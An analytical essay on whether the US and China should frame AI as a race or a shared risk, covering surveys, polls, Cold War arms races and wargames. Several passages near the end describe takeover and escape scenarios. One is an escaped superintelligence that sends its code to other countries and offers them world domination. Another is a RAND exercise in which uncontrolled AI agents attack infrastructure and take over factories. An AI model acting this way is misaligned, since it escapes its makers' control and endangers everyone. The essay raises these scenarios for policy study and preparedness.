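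If the US slows AI development for longer than its lead over China, it needs a way to verify that China is slowing too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown would fail and surveys verification methods, some of which one government could use without the other's consent. Its scenario begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten both governments. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A few weeks earlier he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable, so his conditional support commits him to little until inspectors have a working way to verify a freeze.

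#### Does a lead help or hurt cooperation?

The plan has the same difficulty as chip controls, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. The limit on how far America would slow down makes the problem worse, since Beijing would know that American restraint will end as soon as China draws level. The two countries would then be in a close race, when the formal models predict they will cut the most corners. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, argues that risks on the scale he describes require rules that extend beyond one coalition. It recommends that the United Nations begin work on verification before the next big advance.

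Supporters of a lead reply that it strengthens America's bargaining position. A government that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits, and the leader has chips and technology to offer in return. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes the related argument that the countries in front can shape the rules and norms for AI.

A simple example supports part of this reply. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1 and a defeat 0, and that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that means a loss of 2 for each country. With even odds of winning, each country expects 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.125 from racing. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it expects about 0.47 and China about −0.22. If a safe joint project would produce benefits worth 1 in total, the United States would demand almost half of them, while China would accept a much smaller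 share. The two countries together gain 0.75 by avoiding the race, whether the odds are even or favor the United States. The American lead therefore gets Washington better terms without making an agreement more valuable overall, and it gives American leaders more reason to think they do not need one.

The reply also works only if Chinese leaders believe that they would lose the race and that it is dangerous. If they expect to catch up, they can wait for better terms. If they think the danger is small, being behind may only persuade them to take more risks.

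## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to each framing

In September 2026, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, but polls from earlier that year suggest that many American voters would accept stricter rules even if they reduced the country's lead somewhat. Surveys can measure whether an argument persuades people and which policies they say they would accept. They cannot show which framing is right, because public worry about a catastrophe or a Chinese victory does not make either more likely.

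### Do the arguments change minds?

To test whether a framing changes people's minds, researchers have to give different arguments to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in a January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 adults, weighted to match the US population, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*.

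Everyone read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons, hacking and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further text, which GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

- The nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo from a national security official, who wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning" the race.
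- The war-risks text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that cyber and nuclear weapons could then escalate a conflict automatically. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if people managed it properly.

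Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

| Text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
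|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks text had a clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the effect was smaller than that figure suggests. The published answers imply that the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

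Even this effect may be due to chance. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, and if no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking statistically significant would still be about one in four. The common-humanity text also described the danger in the same words as the war-risks text, yet it had no clear effect. If the difference was real, it must have come from the quotations. Musk's mention of a world war may have alarmed people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them.

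The nationalist text made no measurable difference, perhaps because the opening passage had already told everyone about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of further nationalist argument on people who had already heard about the race, not how people respond when they first hear of it.

Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 in the war-risks group, which suggests that the warning made a few more people see a conflict.

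Few later experiments compare the two framings. In the closest one, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021 and randomly varied the message (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails concerned economics and geopolitics, including competition with China. Others concerned social and ethical harms, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Legislators were equally likely to engage with either kind.

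Engagement here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured interest rather than persuasion. A wrongful arrest is also very different from a catastrophe that would harm everyone. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites other studies in which support for rules rose after people learned of specific risks, such as discrimination and misuse in surveillance, but these too are mostly harms to particular people.

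No later experiment on the public appears to have directly compared fear of a Chinese lead with fear of losing control of AI. The 2019 report predates ChatGPT and the accidents of 2026, so it is a weak guide to what would persuade voters now.

### Choosing between packages of rules

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

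Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, choosing proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. But both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs, and the figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

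Safety came first in all seven countries, but the result was weaker in China (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no real preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The Chinese p-value falls below that cutoff without the weights that Lundgren and Tallberg used to make their samples more representative. The Chinese preference for safety is therefore better described as small and uncertain than as absent.

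Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Any treaty on frontier AI would require the most restraint from China and the United States, the two countries where the public did not favour international rules. Americans were similarly divided in a different kind of survey, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters that May, in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and the same share of Republicans favoured independence.

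About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers do not explain the result.

The wording of the experiment limits what it can show about the two framings. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from unfair dismissal as easily as from extinction, and more innovation is not the same as a lead over a rival. Someone who fears a Chinese victory might also want safety in the workplace and speed in military research. People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, as we would expect from the absolute-harm framing, but the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else could explain both the beliefs and the preference.

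Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than other respondents. If officials resemble them, policy could lean further towards innovation than most voters want.

### How the question builds in the answer

Most polls on the subject ask Americans about leadership, rules, or a choice between the two. The results vary with the drawbacks the question mentions.

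Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

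The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) mentions no downside of leading, such as weaker safeguards. Neither does the question reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), in which 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to its 43% gives a similar total of 77%.

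Results change when a question names a tradeoff, but not always in the same direction. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted a month earlier, more people said the bigger risk was light regulation of AI companies than said it was strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. But when the research company Public First made Americans choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if a country like China took the lead, more chose the frontier.

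| Poll | What the question weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Importance of US leadership, with no cost | 43% extremely or very important |
| RAND | Importance of US leadership, with no cost | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10 |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | Risk of light rules against risk of strict rules that may help China | 43% light rules, 33% strict rules, 23% unsure |
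| Public First | The frontier against responsible development that may let China lead | 43% frontier, 35% responsible development |

In the last three questions, caution may lose America its lead, but staying ahead has no stated downside, such as a greater chance of disaster. In that respect they assume the relative-advantage framing, which makes the support for rules in two of them more impressive. The statements in the 2019 experiment were better balanced because they included a downside for each policy, and about half of the respondents agreed with each statement.

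The phrase "ceding the lead" also implies that America has one. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were unsure. A voter who believes China already leads gives up less by choosing strict rules, or may not accept the premise. Beliefs about who is ahead also seem to depend on the poll. Futurism reports another Public First survey in which 51% of Americans put their own country ahead. The answer options could explain part of the difference, since about half of Pew's respondents said the two countries were equal or that they weren't sure.

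Other polls build in the absolute-harm framing. In one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures. On the other side, America's New Majority Project found that more Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI, rather than rapid AI development at home, the greater risk to their safety. The project advises readers that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions.

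A sponsor can also influence a poll through the subjects it chooses to compare. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor in March, describes a poll in which guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, paid for the poll. Measuring support for each goal separately does not show which one people would give up, since someone can support both. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, majorities of voters wanted stricter rules and also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

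Many Americans' support for restraint also depends on what other countries do. In research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other nations developed them first. This resembles a trust dilemma. Pollsters who ask only whether America should slow down will miss people whose answer depends on what China does.

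Public support for regulating AI does not commit officials to doing it. Swartz found that more Republican voters favoured regulating AI than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China, yet a Republican president rejected a slowdown five months later. Voters can also support guardrails and still choose a candidate for other reasons, although the Human Artistry Campaign called AI a "vote-moving issue".

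### What Chinese respondents say

Much less evidence comes from China. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often become influential. About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, and only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

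Chinese respondents were far more supportive of regulating AI than of stopping it. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. In an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, about 27% of Chinese respondents supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91% supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for models used in social services.

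Corvino and Li also report that 61% of the students disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". They take this as support for cooperation, but the wording probably exaggerates that support, because a student who expected AI to be unsafe either way would also have disagreed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's later and broader Chinese sample, people preferred national rules.

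Fear of the authorities may also affect the answers. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and the answers about regulation and cooperation matched what the government wanted to hear. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the Chinese debate about AI is quiet because of state control, not because people consent. If so, weak public support for a pause is little evidence of what Chinese citizens would accept if their government proposed one. A government that does not face competitive elections also has less need for their approval.

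## Past arms races and simulated AI races

Unlike survey respondents, governments that believed they were in an arms race have had to act on their fears. Historians can now compare what some of those governments believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. Nuclear and biological weapons are the closest precedents for AI, because they could shift the balance of power and also cause a catastrophe for everyone.

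### The atomic bomb

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would have one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger, and by 1942 the Manhattan Project had begun. That same year German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept only a modest research programme. The Americans learned this only in November 1944, when an intelligence team in Strasbourg seized a German physicist's papers.

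The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The government had already spent most of the project's eventual $2 billion cost, Japan was still fighting, and some American leaders expected the bomb to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, but his colleagues stayed. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

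The original reason for the race had therefore disappeared at least eight months before the bomb existed. This counts against the argument that a country with a safety lead will slow down, because in 1944 the leading country found new reasons to hurry. The test is imperfect, though, because a government at peace would have had fewer such reasons.

American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. It needed four, partly because spies had given it the American design.

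In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Some writers want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, which Rendall and colleagues expect to face some of the same obstacles.

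### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the other services. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

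The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower suspected this, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few Soviet missiles, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four.

By then Kennedy was expanding the American arsenal, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that with better information the United States would not have needed so large a force, and that each side's precautions had led the other to build more. Many historians think American superiority was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

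Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying on AI with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The comparison is closest for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Sam Altman's 2017 account of a Chinese AGI project, and weaker for claims about Chinese capability in general, because anyone can download and test China's open models.

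Governments can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic test came years before most American analysts expected it, so a government that learned only from the missile gap might dismiss a correct warning. Both cases show how valuable accurate information was. Satellites could settle the missile argument by photographing launch sites. They can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are doing.

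### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, since the wind can carry germs in the wrong direction and infections take days to develop. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

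That last worry fits both framings. An epidemic could spread far beyond the country that started it, and a cheap weapon would reduce the advantage of a country that could afford expensive ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989.

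Supporters of a race see this history as evidence that promises without verification can't be trusted. But the cheating did not give Moscow a decisive advantage, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The United States could safely show restraint because it was giving up something it hardly needed. A government that expects superintelligence to defeat every other weapon could not safely promise the same restraint without inspections.

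The secret programme also endangered the country that ran it, since the people who died in Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. In this respect it resembles a race to superintelligence more closely than the missile race does.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, served both framings. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries left fewer ways for a nuclear war to start, which was good for everyone, and also protected the lead of the countries that already had the bomb.

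This combination helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could write the treaty together in the middle of an arms race. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine had them in 2025. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive.

The unequal terms caused problems. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested its first nuclear device in 1974. China and France stayed out until 1992. Iraq joined but built a secret weapons programme, which inspectors missed before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly checked the sites Iraq had declared.

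An AI treaty similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China keep their most capable models while other countries accepted limits in exchange for access to useful systems. It could help keep dangerous models from terrorists, and the two leading countries could support it without trusting each other much. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the nuclear powers' arsenals, and the world's stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. If the main danger is that a leading American or Chinese laboratory loses control of its own system, a treaty that restrains only other countries would not address it.

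### What carries over to AI

The American and Soviet governments owned their bomb programmes and could have ended them by order. Private companies build frontier AI, and officials often learn what a model can do from the company that made it. Unlike the bomb programmes, these companies also sell to the public. Nixon's decision took no popular product off the market, but a limit on frontier AI would reduce companies' revenue and deprive users of a service, so it would meet resistance that earlier arms agreements did not.

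AI is also more like biology than missiles to inspect. A laboratory that can make a vaccine can often make a weapon, and a data centre that can train a medical model can also train one that breaks into networks. Large clusters of chips, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive and hard to hide, which is one reason Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project. But a spy can copy a finished model, unlike a warhead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help inspectors monitor an agreement, but governments would first have to trust that AI.

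The largest difference is that a superintelligence might act against its makers. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated that it could not, and the project continued. They could largely settle the question by calculation because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, because its behaviour would depend on goals that its makers might have failed to control.

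Unlike an escaped pathogen, an escaped superintelligence could plan, so it could exploit the rivalry between governments. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, who suggests that it might send its code to countries with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that feared only its rivals would have good reason to accept the offer.

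They also warn against taking too much comfort from the Cold War ending without a nuclear war. Even if the chance of one had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 45%. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable over several centuries.

### Role-playing a race to advanced AI

Nobody has seen a completed AI race, so researchers also simulate them. The longest-running series of simulations is Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators ran 43 games in about four years. Teams of players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. They choose which research to pursue and which policies to adopt as AI becomes more powerful, while facilitators judge the results and introduce new events.

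Teams often ended up racing, and the facilitators found that games seldom ended well unless teams with strong reasons to compete cooperated. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Technology theft could eliminate a team's lead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These results match several predictions of the formal models, but they are not fully independent evidence, because people who design games about AI races have often read the same theories.

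#### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND uses its Infinite Potential exercises to study how American officials might respond to a sudden crisis. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 exercises by late 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. A typical exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. In each turn, experts brief the players, who then discuss what to recommend.

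*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise that begins with the fear of losing relative advantage. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

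Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. All had the same briefing, so more information about China's plans would probably not have been enough to make them agree. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive steps, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

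*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different simulated crisis. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
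|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to move first around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent out of control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought the United States could not choose both responses, because it could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help. A week later in the story, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories around the world. A president who had already moved against China would have alienated the partner the United States most needed.

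Here the choice between the two framings depends on who was responsible for the attack, which investigators could establish. In every run, some players wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks. Players also wanted backup systems for essential infrastructure and a plan for shutting down compromised machines. Backups and a shutdown plan would be useful whoever was responsible, so people who disagree about the main danger could still agree to pay for them.

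*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent exercise on advanced AI and biological threats. The capabilities identified in the exercise included monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, detecting outbreaks early and gathering more intelligence. Western governments lacked much of this when the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

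### How the design shapes the result

Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese crash programme, although there was little public evidence of one. Robot Insurgency ends with a loss of control because Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise that risk. Since the designers chose these events, neither scenario can show how likely they are. Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

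The choice of players also affects what a game can show. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All of them played advisers to an American president, so the exercise could not test whether Beijing would have agreed to help. A game with a Chinese team, such as Intelligence Rising, depends on how well its players understand the Chinese leadership. Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which may make them bolder or more generous than officials would be in a real crisis.

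Repeating a game does not remove these problems. If the rules make cheating easy to hide, agreements will tend to collapse however many times the designers run the game. In a formal model, a reader can change an assumption and recalculate the result, but in a role-playing game many of the assumptions depend on the facilitator's judgement.

Designers could learn more by varying one assumption at a time. For example, they could randomly assign groups to play Two Moonshots with or without the Chinese programme, and compare how many in each group wanted to accelerate. That would measure how much fear of a rival changes decisions, which is harder to judge when players bring their own beliefs about China and AI.

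Such an experiment needs many groups, and senior officials have little time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an easier method, in which AI models play the leaders of fictional countries in nuclear crises. Models can play thousands of games, and in the experiments the framing of a scenario influenced their strategies. But different models behaved systematically differently, so the results depend partly on which model a researcher chooses. Models may also reason differently from people. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's warning that a machine built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.
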